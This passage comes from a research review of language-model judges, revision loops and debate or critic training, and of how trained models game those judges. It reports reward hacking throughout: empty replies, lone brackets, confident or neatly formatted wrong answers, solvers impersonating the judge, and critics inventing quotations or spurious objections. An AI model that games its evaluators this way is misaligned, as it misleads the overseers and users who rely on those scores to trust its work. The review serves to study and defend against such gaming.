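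Two other studies asked people to assess the revisions, with more encouraging results. *LLM-REVal* (2025) found that GPT-5.5 scored papers higher after revision, with human-written papers gaining 0.3 points. Two annotators then checked whether the revisions to 22 papers addressed the reviewers' original criticisms, and the results were consistent with the higher scores. Addressing a criticism doesn't always make a paper better, but it involves more than changing the vocabulary.

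*A Multi-Stage Agentic Framework for Effective Counter-Narrative Generation and Refinement* (2026) tested revised replies to propaganda about subjects such as NATO. Two people compared 360 pairs of replies. They agreed with the judge about persuasiveness when it gave the two replies very different scores, but agreed with it little or not at all about emotional engagement or how likely readers were to share a reply. The researchers changed the prompts in response, and in a second test people reliably noticed the improvement. Revision against a language model's scores can therefore produce gains that people recognise, at least after researchers have used human ratings to correct the process.

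These studies show that newer judges still have errors that revision can exploit, but not how often the revised version is worse than the draft. None of them repeats the essay experiment on a current model, with people marking every version without knowing its place in the sequence.

### Separating the judge from the loop

The simplest precaution is to give the judge a new context in each round, so that it sees the latest version but not its own earlier advice. The judge still needs the user's request and any source documents. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) tested a judge that could not see the task. On instruction following, the system did worse with this judge's feedback than with none, and each extra round lowered the results further.

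Another precaution is to limit the number of rounds. When GPT-3.5 revised the essays, the annotators saw little improvement after the first rewrite, and the models that Pásztor and colleagues trained also gained little after their first revision. Wahi's system allows at most three attempts after a rejection, partly because each objection gives the reviser more information about what will satisfy that judge. But a low limit can cut off real gains. The annotators' marks for GPT-4's essays rose in the later rounds, and on questions with right answers, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did better when it had to write at least three drafts. A loop can run longer when something other than a language model's judgment can end it. In *WinSyn* (2026), a system that generates test questions for businesses, a program with fixed rules decides whether the output is valid, and the loop also has a maximum number of rounds.

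Finally, the judge that guided the revisions should not also decide whether they worked. *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (2026) gave the writing models the same 26-item rubric that the judge used, and acknowledges that higher scores may only reflect writing to the rubric. A different language model is a better check, but it may share the first one's preferences. In *Reels-RSI* (2026), which revises explainer videos, a human agreed with the minority when the judges disagreed. In one of those cases, the judge used in the revision loop had consistently preferred the new video only when it was shown second.

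Human raters who compare the first and last versions in random order, without knowing which is which, avoid most of these problems. Using them in every round is too expensive, but a modest sample of their comparisons can show whether the judge's scores still track quality. Their ratings remain an independent test only if developers don't use them to tune the process. Wahi adjusted a judge's instructions on 15 code directories until the judge matched the human scores 80% of the time. On the full set of 54 directories, most of which had reference scores from another model, the judge matched the reference scores 51.9% of the time.

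## Does training teach the reviser to game its judge?

If a model tricks a judge that guides revision within a conversation, only that answer is affected. But training changes the model's parameters, so a trick that wins comparisons can turn up in every later answer. In one run by Pásztor and colleagues, the Leader and the Follower each won 85% of the votes with empty replies. The Leader did this without ever seeing a draft, so the run doesn't show whether a reviser is more or less likely than other models to game its judge.

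### Two opposing arguments

A trained reviser may be especially prone to gaming its judge because it is rewarded for producing an answer that the judge rates above one known draft. The judge's ratings reflect what people prefer, plus some error, and the reviser gains as much from pushing that error in its favor as from improving the answer.

Suppose two revisions keep the draft's content, and people like both as much as the draft. One sounds more confident, and the judge gives it a 65% chance of beating the draft instead of 50%. In the exact solution of the Follower's objective, this multiplies the odds of the confident version by e^(0.15/τF), where τF is the weight of the Follower's KL penalty. That factor is about 4.5 when τF is 0.1. When τF is 0.001, the value Pásztor and colleagues chose for their main comparison, it is e^150, and the Follower would almost always write the confident version.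 The reviser can copy the draft's substance and change only the tone, whereas a model that can't see the draft has to produce a good answer before its tone can win the comparison.

On the other hand, the draft may keep the reviser's answers reasonable. It is already a full answer, so a reviser that stays close to it is unlikely to produce an empty reply. The KL penalty should help, because the Follower's reference model is given the same draft, so the penalty discourages replies that would be unusual as revisions of it. The reward is also a probability, so it can't exceed 1, while a reward model's score may keep rising as answers become stranger.

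The anchor was weaker than it could have been in the main experiments, where the judge penalised unchanged drafts. The KL penalty also guarantees less than it may seem to. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, shows that if the judge's error on every answer lies within a range of width M, training can change the average error by at most

M · √(KL/2)

With M equal to 1, a KL divergence of 0.02 limits the change in average error to 0.1. At a divergence of 2 the limit is 1, which gives no protection because the average error can't change by more than 1 anyway. In the earlier example of a 500-token answer, a 5% change per token amounted to a divergence of about 24.

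Distance from the reference model also doesn't show where the judge is wrong. Gupta, Fisch and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Preference Hacking in Policy Optimization with Pessimism*, call the KL penalty a blunt tool for this reason. The model games the judge if the penalty is too weak and learns little if it is too strong. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) reports that training without the penalty was vulnerable to gaming with an ordinary reward model. With a reward model adjusted to be pessimistic, it found good policies far from the reference model that the usual penalty would have excluded.

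Both cases are arguments that no published study appears to have tested directly. A direct test would train two models against the same judge, show the draft to only one of them, and measure the quality of their answers independently of that judge. The closest experiments train models that answer without a draft, so they show what training against a judge can do by itself.

### A model trained on its own verdicts

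In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Chenyu Zhou trained Qwen3 models to write answers they would accept themselves, using school maths problems from GSM8K. Each model wrote four answers per training question and judged them without seeing the right answer. Zhou paired accepted answers with rejected ones to the same question, then used DPO to make the accepted ones more likely. Zhou also checked the final answers against the answer key, but did not use the results for judging or training.

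These models normally do well at school maths, so Zhou lowered their accuracy by switching off their reasoning and asking only for a final answer and a short trace. The 4B model then answered about one question in five correctly.

On the 1,319 test questions, training raised the share of answers the judge accepted from 0.72 to 0.94, averaged over three runs. Accuracy went from 0.21 to 0.20. The judge was already accepting many wrong answers before training, when the gap between acceptance and accuracy was 0.51. Training widened that gap by 0.23.

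The judge's verdicts appear to be the cause. In a control run where Zhou used the answer key to choose the training pairs instead, accuracy rose by 3 points and the gap barely changed. The model also wasn't exploiting a preference for long answers, since the wrong answers that the judge accepted were shorter after training. Those answers were neatly laid out but contained arithmetic errors.

The gap can't grow without limit. Let a be the model's accuracy, f the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, and m the share of right answers that it rejects. Then

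pass rate = a · (1 − m) + (1 − a) · f

gap = pass rate − a = (1 − a) · f − a · m ≤ 1 − a

The last step holds because f is at most 1 and a · m is never negative. If self-training leaves accuracy unchanged, as it roughly did here, the accuracy before training sets the ceiling:

| Model and task | Accuracy before training | Largest possible gap | Gap after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, maths, reasoning off | 0.209 | 0.791 | 0.735 |
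| 8B, maths, reasoning off | 0.320 | 0.680 | 0.620 |
| 4B, maths, reasoning on | 0.836 | 0.164 | 0.086 |
| 4B, factual questions (TruthfulQA) | 0.893 | 0.107 | −0.041 |

The bound holds for any judge, because no pass rate can exceed 1. It limits how much gaming is possible but doesn't predict how much will happen. The gap of 0.086 with reasoning on is weak reassurance, because the judge still accepted 54% of that model's wrong answers. The gap was small mainly because the model gave few wrong answers. Both figures come from a single training run.

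The reviser doesn't always learn to game its judge, even when there is room to do so. Zhou repeated the experiment five times with Google's Gemma-3-12B, which was right on about a quarter of the questions. In three runs, the pass rate rose by 16 to 21 points with no real change in accuracy. In the other two, it didn't rise.

### Why more judges did not help

The trained model's errors also fooled judges that had taken no part in its training. These are the shares of wrong answers that each judge accepted in one of the three runs:

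| Judge | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the model itself) | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma all accept | 44% | 55% |

The last row shows a strict panel in which any one of three judges from different companies can reject an answer. It still accepted more than half of the wrong ones. Zhou attributes this to a weakness the judges share, which is that they all respond to how plausible an answer looks, so a more plausible-looking answer is more likely to get past all of them at once. Under that assumption, Zhou proves that no rule for combining the verdicts will help if an extra acceptance never makes the panel less likely to accept.

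The measured overlap between the judges' mistakes was modest, though. If the mistakes had been independent, the panel would still have accepted 47% of the wrong answers, because each judge accepted so many. Training against one judge was the bigger problem, because it had made all the judges worse at rejecting wrong answers.

Using the panel as the training reward made the problem even worse. The panel went from accepting 41% of wrong answers to accepting 73%, averaged over three runs, and the 14B judge, which wasn't on the panel, went from 56% to 85%. Accuracy didn't change.

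### A judge that answers first

The judge, Qwen3-4B, got 93% of these problems right with reasoning on and no answer shown. When told to work out the solution itself and reject anything doubtful, it still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers. Zhou then required it to write down its own answer before comparing, and to accept the model's answer only if the two matched. With this change it accepted 1.2% of the wrong answers, even though it could see the model's answer throughout.

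That figure probably reflects a single mistake, because the model got about 90 of the test's 128 questions wrong. A larger test supports that figure. When the judge solved all 1,319 questions without seeing the model's answers, it accepted about 1% of the wrong answers and 97% of the right ones.

A judge that reaches its answer independently accepts a wrong answer only when it makes the same mistake. The share of wrong answers it accepts therefore can't exceed its own error rate, about 7% here, and this limit explains the improvement. A rate of 71.9% shows that the judge wasn't working independently, whatever its instructions were. Zhou credits the improvement to committing first, but the acceptance rule also changed, from an overall verdict to an exact match, and the experiment doesn't separate the effects of the two changes.

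The remedy also worked during training. When Zhou rewarded answers that matched the judge's independent solution, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers across three runs. The new reward prevented gaming but left the model's accuracy at maths about the same.

Committing first doesn't help a judge that can't solve the problem. Zhou had Qwen3-1.7B write 16 programs for each of 120 coding problems and let a judge pick one. With an 8B judge, committing first reduced the gap between the judge's approval and the programs' real success rate from 0.38 to 0.23. When the 1.7B model judged its own programs, the gap grew from 0.59 to 0.64. The method is therefore least useful when the model being trained is more capable than its judge.

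Although these experiments didn't train a reviser, the remedy would suit one on questions with a right answer. If the draft and the revision reach the same result, a judge that only checks whether the result matches its own has to treat them as equal, even if the revision sounds more confident. Matters of taste have no independent answer for the judge to commit to. For example, a judge that had written its own one-line summary of a document couldn't reasonably reject a good paragraph-long summary for not matching it. Zhou suggests that a judge could instead commit to a rubric, a list of criteria fixed before it sees the answer.

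### Training against a rubric

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tested how reliable fixed criteria are as a reward. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and scientific questions, each with its own weighted rubric. A judge marked every criterion as met or not met, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria met.

One set of models was trained against a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and another against a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. A reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the same answers with the same rubrics but did not influence the training. On the original model's answers, the weak judge agreed with the panel on 83% of the medical criteria and 76% of the scientific ones, while the strong judge agreed on 92% of both.

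Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training judge had just begun to mark as met. They measured what share of these, by weight, all three panel members rejected:

| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

Some of these false credits may be noise, because a judge whose verdicts vary at random will keep crediting new criteria. The rise in false credits under the weak judge is therefore better evidence of gaming than their starting level. Results on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark with criteria written by physicians, are also consistent with gaming. The model trained with the weak judge reached its best score at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the one trained with the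 strong judge was still improving at the end. Training 14B and 32B models against the weak judge produced the same pattern in medicine, so using a larger model didn't solve the problem.

The judges made three ordinary kinds of mistake. In 36% of the mistakes, the judge gave credit when the answer met only part of a criterion. In 35%, it credited something the answer had left unstated, and in 29% it accepted a loose match, such as the right topic without the required claim. The strong judge made the same kinds of mistake in similar proportions, but only about a seventh as many.

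The rubrics themselves were a second problem, which a better judge didn't solve. In the medical run with the strong judge, a panel of three judges preferred the trained model to the original on 86% of prompts when they used the rubrics. Without the rubrics, they preferred the original on 78% of prompts. On a seven-point scale, training raised completeness by 1.1 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.9, relevance by 1.1 and conciseness by 2.9.

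Mahmoud and colleagues suggest this happened because 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 9% covered errors and other things to avoid. It is easier to list what a good answer should include than all the ways it could go wrong. Their evidence is a correlation from one training run per setting, and language models made all the comparisons. But it shows that committing to criteria in advance protects only the qualities the criteria cover.

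A reviser could be especially likely to game rubrics of this kind. The draft shows which criteria are still unmet, and the easiest way to meet more of them is to keep the draft and add facts and disclaimers. Mahmoud and colleagues trained models only to write single answers, so this remains a prediction.

### Which errors does training find?

A judge may have many weaknesses that a model never discovers. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tested whether they could predict which weakness a model would exploit first. Their judges compared maths answers with a reference solution, but some also accepted replies that contained no answer, such as a lone curly bracket or the words "Thought process:".

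Their prediction is based on a reply's *exposure*, which is how often the model writes such a reply before training multiplied by how often the judge accepts it. A trick is harmless if the model never tries it or the judge never rewards it.

Only 19 of 174,760 replies from the original model used any of the 14 types of trick, which was too few for this test. The researchers added the tricks to the model's fine-tuning data at different rates, then trained it with GRPO and no KL penalty. The model learned to exploit its judge in 12 of 36 runs. The trick it exploited first had the highest exposure in all 12 of those runs, but the highest acceptance rate in only 6. In the three runs without added tricks, the model did not game the judge within 300 steps.

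A judge's general accuracy was a poor guide to whether it would be exploited. Of two related judges, the more accurate one (97.9% against 93.3%) was exploited in all three runs on hard questions, and the other in only one. The more accurate judge accepted the lone bracket on 63% of problems, and the other on 13%.

All 12 cases also involved hard questions. Under GRPO, an accepted answer gets a larger advantage when fewer answers in its group are accepted. In a group of eight, the advantage is about 2.5 if the judge accepts only one answer and about 0.5 for each if it accepts six. On a hard question, a trick may be the only answer the judge accepts, so it would get the larger advantage.

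Measuring exposure is one way to settle the two arguments about revisers case by case. A reviser is probably less likely to produce a lone bracket, because it has a full draft to build on, but being asked to improve that draft probably makes it more likely to add length and adopt a more confident tone. Before training, developers could collect ordinary revisions, count how often such changes appear without any real improvement, and measure how often the judge rewards them. Lyu and colleagues haven't tested their prediction on revisers, or on judges that compare two answers.

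Wahi asks a related question, whether gaming is worse when developers train a model's weights, select among its answers or rewrite its prompt. The paper reports no new experiments on language models. It works through an example with five possible answers and two faulty judges. One overrates two rare, poor answers, and the other overrates a worthless answer that the model already gives half the time. The average true quality starts at 0.31. This is where it ends under the strongest pressure in the example, with the training and selection figures in the last row worked out from Wahi's formulas:

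| Judge's main error | Training the weights | Selecting from 4,096 answers | Rewriting the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overrates rare, poor answers | 0.40, after a peak of 0.67 | 0.10, after a peak of 0.68 | 0.60 |
| Overrates a common, worthless answer | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.04 |

Prompting looks safest with the first judge only because Wahi's stand-in for it can't concentrate on the rarest answers. With the second judge, prompting ends slightly below training because it can reach the judge's mistake without moving far. The order of the three methods depends on the numbers chosen, so the example shows that no fixed ranking holds, but not which method is riskier in practice.

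Wahi notes that a prompt can make a trick more common, selection can then favor it, and fine-tuning on the selected answers can make it permanent. Developers follow this sequence when they train a model on its best-scoring revisions.

### Are preference models easier to exploit than reward models?

The leader-and-follower game replaces a reward model with a preference function, which would be a poor choice if preference functions were easier to game. Formenti and colleagues, who mainly study how to search for a judge's errors, argue in an appendix that preference functions can be easier to game, though they call the argument heuristic.

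They imagine K answers to one prompt, with n votes on every pair. The true probability that people prefer answer i to answer j is ½ + r(i) − r(j), so one score per answer describes people's preferences perfectly. A preference model estimates each pair from its own n votes. A reward model estimates each answer's score from all the comparisons that involve it, so it has far more votes to work with. With probability at least 1 − δ, the largest error on any pair is at most

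- preference model: √( log(K(K − 1)/δ) / (2n) )
- reward model: √( 2(K − 1) · log(2K/δ) / (nK²) )

With 20 answers, 100 votes per pair and δ = 0.05, the limits are 0.21 and 0.08. Their ratio grows roughly with the square root of K.

The real errors also differ in this example, which these upper limits alone don't prove. If all 20 answers are equally good, the typical error on a pair is 5 percentage points for the preference model and 1.6 for the reward model. The difference matters because a reviser looks for the answer with the best estimated chance of beating the draft. When the 19 alternatives are no better than the draft, the one that looks best would have an estimated chance of winning of about 59% under the preference model and 52% under the reward model.

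But the example assumes that a single score fits, which isn't true of the three-group population with the summaries. There, the same reward estimate would be wrong by 17 points on every pair, however many people voted. With 87 votes per pair, the preference model already has a 95% chance of doing better. The reward model's advantage therefore depends on cycles being weak, as they were in the human votes from Chatbot Arena.

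Real preference models are neural networks, so they too apply what they learn from some comparisons to others. The appendix doesn't show how much of the disadvantage remains.

*Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence from tests of four open models as judges. The researchers took pairs of answers from MT-Bench and rewrote the one the judge had ranked lower to be more assertive, wordier or more flattering. The rewrite reversed the judge's preference about 35% of the time when the judge compared the two answers directly, but only 9% of the time when it scored each answer separately from 1 to 7.

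This closely resembles the confident revision in the argument that revisers are especially exposed. In a second test, the judges had to assess only whether answers followed the formatting instructions, and both answers followed all of them. When the judges scored the answers separately, the scores were equal in 85% to 93% of cases, but when they compared the answers directly, they declared a tie in only 2% to 7%. A judge that has to choose between two equally good answers tends to look for some other difference, which a reviser can supply.

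Separate scoring may be steadier partly because it misses small differences, including real improvements. The MT-Bench test also had no independent measure of quality, so some of the rewritten answers may have deserved to win. Tripathi and colleagues prompted existing models to judge. They did not train a preference model or let another model learn to exploit the judges.

Gupta and colleagues trained models against both reward models and preference models, on summarising documents and acting as a helpful assistant. Both kinds of judge could be gamed. On summaries, a Nash learning method with a preference model levelled off below their own methods, as did ordinary training with a reward model. On the assistant task, the Nash method won as often as their methods, but its answers were much longer and more idiosyncratic. Pessimism, which means training the model against the least favourable judge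 that still fits the human data, helped with both reward models and preference models.

Pessimism is harder to apply to preferences than to reward scores. Suppose people always prefer answer A to answer B, and nobody has compared either with answer C. A pessimistic reward model tends to give C a low score, so training avoids it. In a preference game, the opponent can play C, and the worst-case assumption is that C beats A. The cautious solution is to write C half the time, although nothing is known about it. Gupta and colleagues avoid this by limiting the opponent to answers that the data cover well. The problem also concerns the Follower in the game of Pásztor and colleagues, because only its KL penalty keeps it near familiar answers.

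Some evidence also supports using comparisons. In *Pref-GRPO* (2025), a study of image generation, training a model to maximise a reward model's scores made its pictures drift toward a dark style. The drift shrank substantially when the researchers used the same scores only to decide which of two images won, and rewarded each image for its share of wins within its group. A win counts the same whatever the margin, so once an image beats the others in its group, raising its score further earns no extra reward.

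This result and the argument of Formenti and colleagues can both be right, because the result is about how training uses a judge's output and the argument is about how accurately the judge learns from people. A developer could follow both by scoring each answer separately, then training only on which one wins. But wins decided by a single set of scores can never form a cycle, so this would give up the main reason for using a preference function.

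## Does it help the judge if the second move attacks the draft instead of improving it?

A judge that overlooks a fault in a draft may also fail to notice when a reviser corrects it. If a program crashes on an empty list, for example, the judge may read a corrected version and see no improvement. A critic can instead suggest running the original on an empty list, which is much easier for the judge than assessing a whole program.

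The reviser and the critic are rewarded in similar ways. In the leader-and-follower game, the Follower's reward rises with the probability that the judge prefers its revision to the draft. A critic's reward is 1 − r, where r is the probability that the judge accepts the draft after reading the criticism. But unlike the reviser, the critic doesn't produce a new answer to replace a rejected draft. The critic also gets as much reward for a false objection as for a true one, as long as the judge believes it.

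A critic can therefore reduce one kind of mistake and increase another. As before, a is the share of drafts that are right, m the share of right ones that the judge rejects, and f the share of wrong ones that it accepts. The judge's accuracy is

a · (1 − m) + (1 − a) · (1 − f)

Suppose 75% of drafts are right, and the judge alone rejects 5% of the right drafts and accepts 60% of the wrong ones, for an accuracy of 81%. If a critic's attacks lead the judge to accept only 20% of the wrong drafts, accuracy rises to 91%. But if the critic's false objections also lead the judge to reject 25% of the right drafts, accuracy falls to 76%, lower than without a critic. As with revision, the benefit is easier to cancel when more of the drafts are right.

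### Critiques that help people find flaws

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models to describe errors in summaries of short texts (*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, 2022). One summary placed a story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique was that the summary should mention that the setting is a video game.

In OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022), people who could read a model's critiques of summaries found about 50% more flaws than people who worked alone. Some summaries contained subtle errors that their human writers had planted, and the critiques raised the share of these that people spotted from 27% to 45%. This is the stronger result, because a longer list of flaws may include trivial ones. But people still missed more than half of the planted errors. The summaries also took only about 10 minutes to check, so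 the experiment doesn't cover answers that people can't evaluate at all.

The models also failed to describe some of the flaws they could detect. Saunders and colleagues trained each model to predict whether an answer had a flaw and to describe the flaw. The models were better at predicting flaws than describing them, and the gap didn't clearly shrink in larger models. This limits how much a critic can help, because a warning that an answer is flawed does little for a judge who can't find the flaw.

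### Two debaters or one adviser?

In a debate, two models argue for different answers and a judge decides between them. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way to train models, hoping that lies would be harder to defend than to refute. Researchers usually compare it with consultancy, where a single adviser argues for one answer that may be wrong.

In early experiments, debate helped the judge more when the debaters could see evidence that the judge couldn't. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reviews two studies from 2024. Khan and colleagues found that debate beat consultancy when only the debaters could read the source passage. The advantage shrank when the judge could read it too, so part of the benefit probably came from quoting evidence that the judge lacked. A team led by Kenton tested maths, code and logic problems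 that the judge could see in full. Debate's gains over consultancy were smaller there, and it didn't consistently beat a judge that answered the question directly.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested debate on human judges without hiding any text from them. In their experiments, each of the 507 participants chose between two statements on an unfamiliar subject, such as the history of supersonic aircraft, and chose again after reading a debate or questioning an adviser. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters, each with three turns of up to 100 words.

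Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% after a consultation. The increase after debate was statistically significant, but the comparison with consultancy is weaker than it looks. The debate group began below the 50% expected from guessing, so a debate that merely made people doubt their first answer would have raised their score. After the discussions, 53 of 92 answers were correct in the debate group and 39 of 80 in the consultancy group, a difference that could easily arise by chance.

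Combining several people's judgments helped a little more. After a debate, majority votes were right 62.5% of the time, up from 43.1%. Letting people discuss the debate with one another added nothing.

The results for language models as judges were mixed:

| Judge | Correct before the debate | Correct after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
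| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the increase for GPT-5.2 and the decrease for Gemma were statistically significant. Most of these judges could already answer most of the questions correctly, so there were more correct answers for a debate to overturn than mistakes for it to fix. One debater in each pair also had to defend a false statement, which Claude Opus 4.5 can do well.

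### When can a weak judge use a critic?

Elasky and colleagues removed the requirement that a model defend a false answer. One model proposes a solution, and a critic decides whether to agree with it. This is close to a commit-then-revise setup, because the critic responds to a fixed draft. A weaker model then judges whether the solution is right. For comparison, the judge also evaluated solutions after hearing only the proposer argue for them, without a critic.

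The tests used 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles. The table gives the critic's effect on macro-F1, a score out of 100 that gives equal weight to identifying right and wrong solutions. The last two columns show how often the judge did its own checking when it reached a correct verdict:

| Proposer and critic | Judge | Effect of the critic | Judge checked, no critic | Judge checked, with critic |
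|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

In the first three pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic wrote. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge often just summarised the critic's opinion. Because these two differences occurred together, the five pairings can't show which one matters more. The size of the effect also depends on the prompt, and the gain for Qwen3.5-122B fell to 7.3 points when the judge was given simpler instructions.

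Where the critic helped, judges accepted wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected right ones about as often as before. This is the useful case in the formula above, where f falls and m stays the same. Accepting wrong solutions is also the more important error to fix if the verdicts serve as rewards, because it teaches the model to write more solutions like them.

Almost all the benefit came from the critic's first message. Verdicts with and without the later rebuttals agreed 94% to 99% of the time in these pairings. On the programming problems, replacing the critic with a second adviser who argued for its own solution didn't produce the same benefit, so extra text alone doesn't explain why the critic helped.

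The judges that used the critic well were about as accurate as the critic. A developer who trusted the critic could therefore use its verdict and skip the judge. A separate judge is worth having when the critic is more capable than the judge but may not be honest. The critics in this experiment were not trained to win, so they had little incentive to mislead the judge.

### Training the critic to win

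*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports an early success with trained debaters. They argued for assigned answers to multiple-choice questions, and half of those answers were wrong.

Prover–verifier training makes the draft easier to check instead of giving the judge a critique to read. As Elasky and colleagues describe it, Kirchner and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained a model, the prover, to write solutions that a small verifier could evaluate. The goal is legible reasoning, not a true conclusion, and a solution that is easy to follow can still be wrong.

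In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a solver and a critic together on competition maths, using one network in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash for both roles. The smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite read each solution and its critique, then voted eight times on whether to accept the solution. If six votes accepted it, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The researchers used the answer key only to measure the results.

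A solver trained against the same judge with no critic soon learned to game the judge. Almost a third of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained commentary that impersonated the judge or a critic. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer, and the solver's accuracy stayed near its peak.

Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with the critic, only about 2 points above the 72.6% peak without it. A solver trained on the answer key reached 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap. The lasting accuracy is more valuable than the 2-point gain, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

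But the critic also learned to game the judge. One version of its prompt told it to confirm correct solutions, and it often did so early in training but rarely by the end. Some of its objections identified steps the solver had skipped, but others were quibbles about the problem's wording, such as whether the numbers had to be real. In early runs without a word limit, the critiques grew longer until the critic won on almost every problem. The successful runs limited critiques to 150 words, and Kenton and colleagues think that without such restrictions, debate training will end in gaming by default. They note that a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues also improved the solver while the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

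Bluffing was worse with a weaker judge. When the researchers switched off the judge's reasoning and limited its replies to fewer than 50 words, the critic routinely invented quotations from the solution or falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem. Letting the solver reply brought its accuracy almost back to the level reached with the stronger judge. Rebuttals did not help in the experiments of Elasky and colleagues. They may have helped here because a critic trained to win makes more false claims that need an answer.

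In another experiment, Kenton and colleagues dropped the critic and showed the judge two independent solutions to compare. The solver gamed this judge even faster than it gamed the judge that saw a single solution, because the judge's choice depended on things other than correctness. Neither solution was a revision of the other, but a judge that compares a draft with its revision may have the same weakness.

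A critic that can tell whether a solution is correct may also fail to convince the judge. The critic learned to classify solutions accurately when the researchers trained it with the answer key, but it improved only slowly when they rewarded it for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. The judge may be part of the problem, since its verdicts were noisy and hard to change.

### Does the critic need training?

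Kenton and colleagues concluded that the critic has to train alongside the solver, because early runs with a fixed critic did no better than runs without one. In *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* (2026), the research group Arcadia Alignment found that a fixed critic was enough.

The researchers imitated training by selecting among samples. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions to each question and 50 critiques of each solution, and a weaker model judged each solution with each of its critiques. The researchers could favour the solutions that did best with the judge and, separately, the critiques that did the most damage.

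On programming problems, selecting solutions by the judge's score alone lowered accuracy. Adding ordinary critiques removed this effect, and using the most damaging critiques instead made no measurable difference. Letting the solver reply raised accuracy further on programming problems and visual puzzles but lowered it on formal proofs.

The main tests used only 28 questions, so they could have missed a modest benefit from a stronger critic. The experiment also relied on selection, which can only pick tricks the model already produces, whereas training can make a rare trick common. The solver therefore had fewer ways to get past a fixed critic than it would have in a long training run.

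### Searching for the judge's mistakes

The second player can also expose errors in the judge itself. In the disagreement game of Formenti and colleagues, the Leader writes a draft and the Follower writes an alternative on which five preference models disagree as much as possible. Leaving out the KL penalties, the objective is

min over π of max over ω of E[Var(p₁, …, p₅)]

where π and ω are again the two players' policies, and each p is one model's estimate of the probability that people prefer the draft to the alternative. If the estimates are 0.9, 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1, the variance is 0.128. If all five are 0.9, it is zero, even if all five models are wrong. The Leader learns to write drafts that leave little room for disagreement.

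Each preference model learned from about 10,000 comparisons, on prompts that the others didn't see. The labels came from DeepSeek-V4-Flash rather than people. On new comparisons, the models' average prediction differed from DeepSeek's label 24.3% of the time. This error rate was 40.6% for the tenth of comparisons where the models disagreed most and 8.0% for the tenth where they disagreed least, so disagreement among the models is a useful but imperfect sign of error.

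Formenti and colleagues then compared the trained Leader and Follower with the untrained model they started from. They set the threshold for high disagreement so that 10% of the untrained pair's comparisons exceeded it. A "clear" error is one where DeepSeek favoured one answer in more than 80% of its verdicts:

| Share of all comparisons | Untrained pair | Trained pair |
|---|---|---|
| High disagreement | 10.0% | 33.7% |
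| High disagreement and an error | 4.4% | 9.6% |
| High disagreement and a clear error | 2.6% | 7.0% |
| Any error | 34.3% | 19.4% |

In one comparison from the game, the question is how many packs of 30 utensils, split equally between knives, forks and spoons, someone needs to get 50 spoons. The Leader reached the right answer, 5, through muddled reasoning, while the Follower gave a short, clear reply with the wrong answer, 17. A human label on this pair would help teach the judge to put correctness ahead of clarity.

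Training more than doubled the number of high-disagreement errors per comparison generated. But having a human label a comparison costs much more than generating one, and a developer who pays per label would find more errors without training the game. Of the trained pair's high-disagreement comparisons, 29.7% were errors, compared with roughly 44% for the untrained pair. Even among comparisons picked at random from the untrained pair, 34.3% were errors. Counting only clear errors, the rates among high-disagreement comparisons were about 22% for the trained pair and 26% for the untrained pair.

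The trained pair could still be worth using if it finds the errors that a model would exploit in training, which may differ from those in ordinary answers. Formenti and colleagues didn't test this. They also didn't retrain the preference models on the errors they found, so it isn't known whether the search makes a judge more reliable. And because DeepSeek's judgments determined what counted as an error, people might agree with the preference models in some of those cases.

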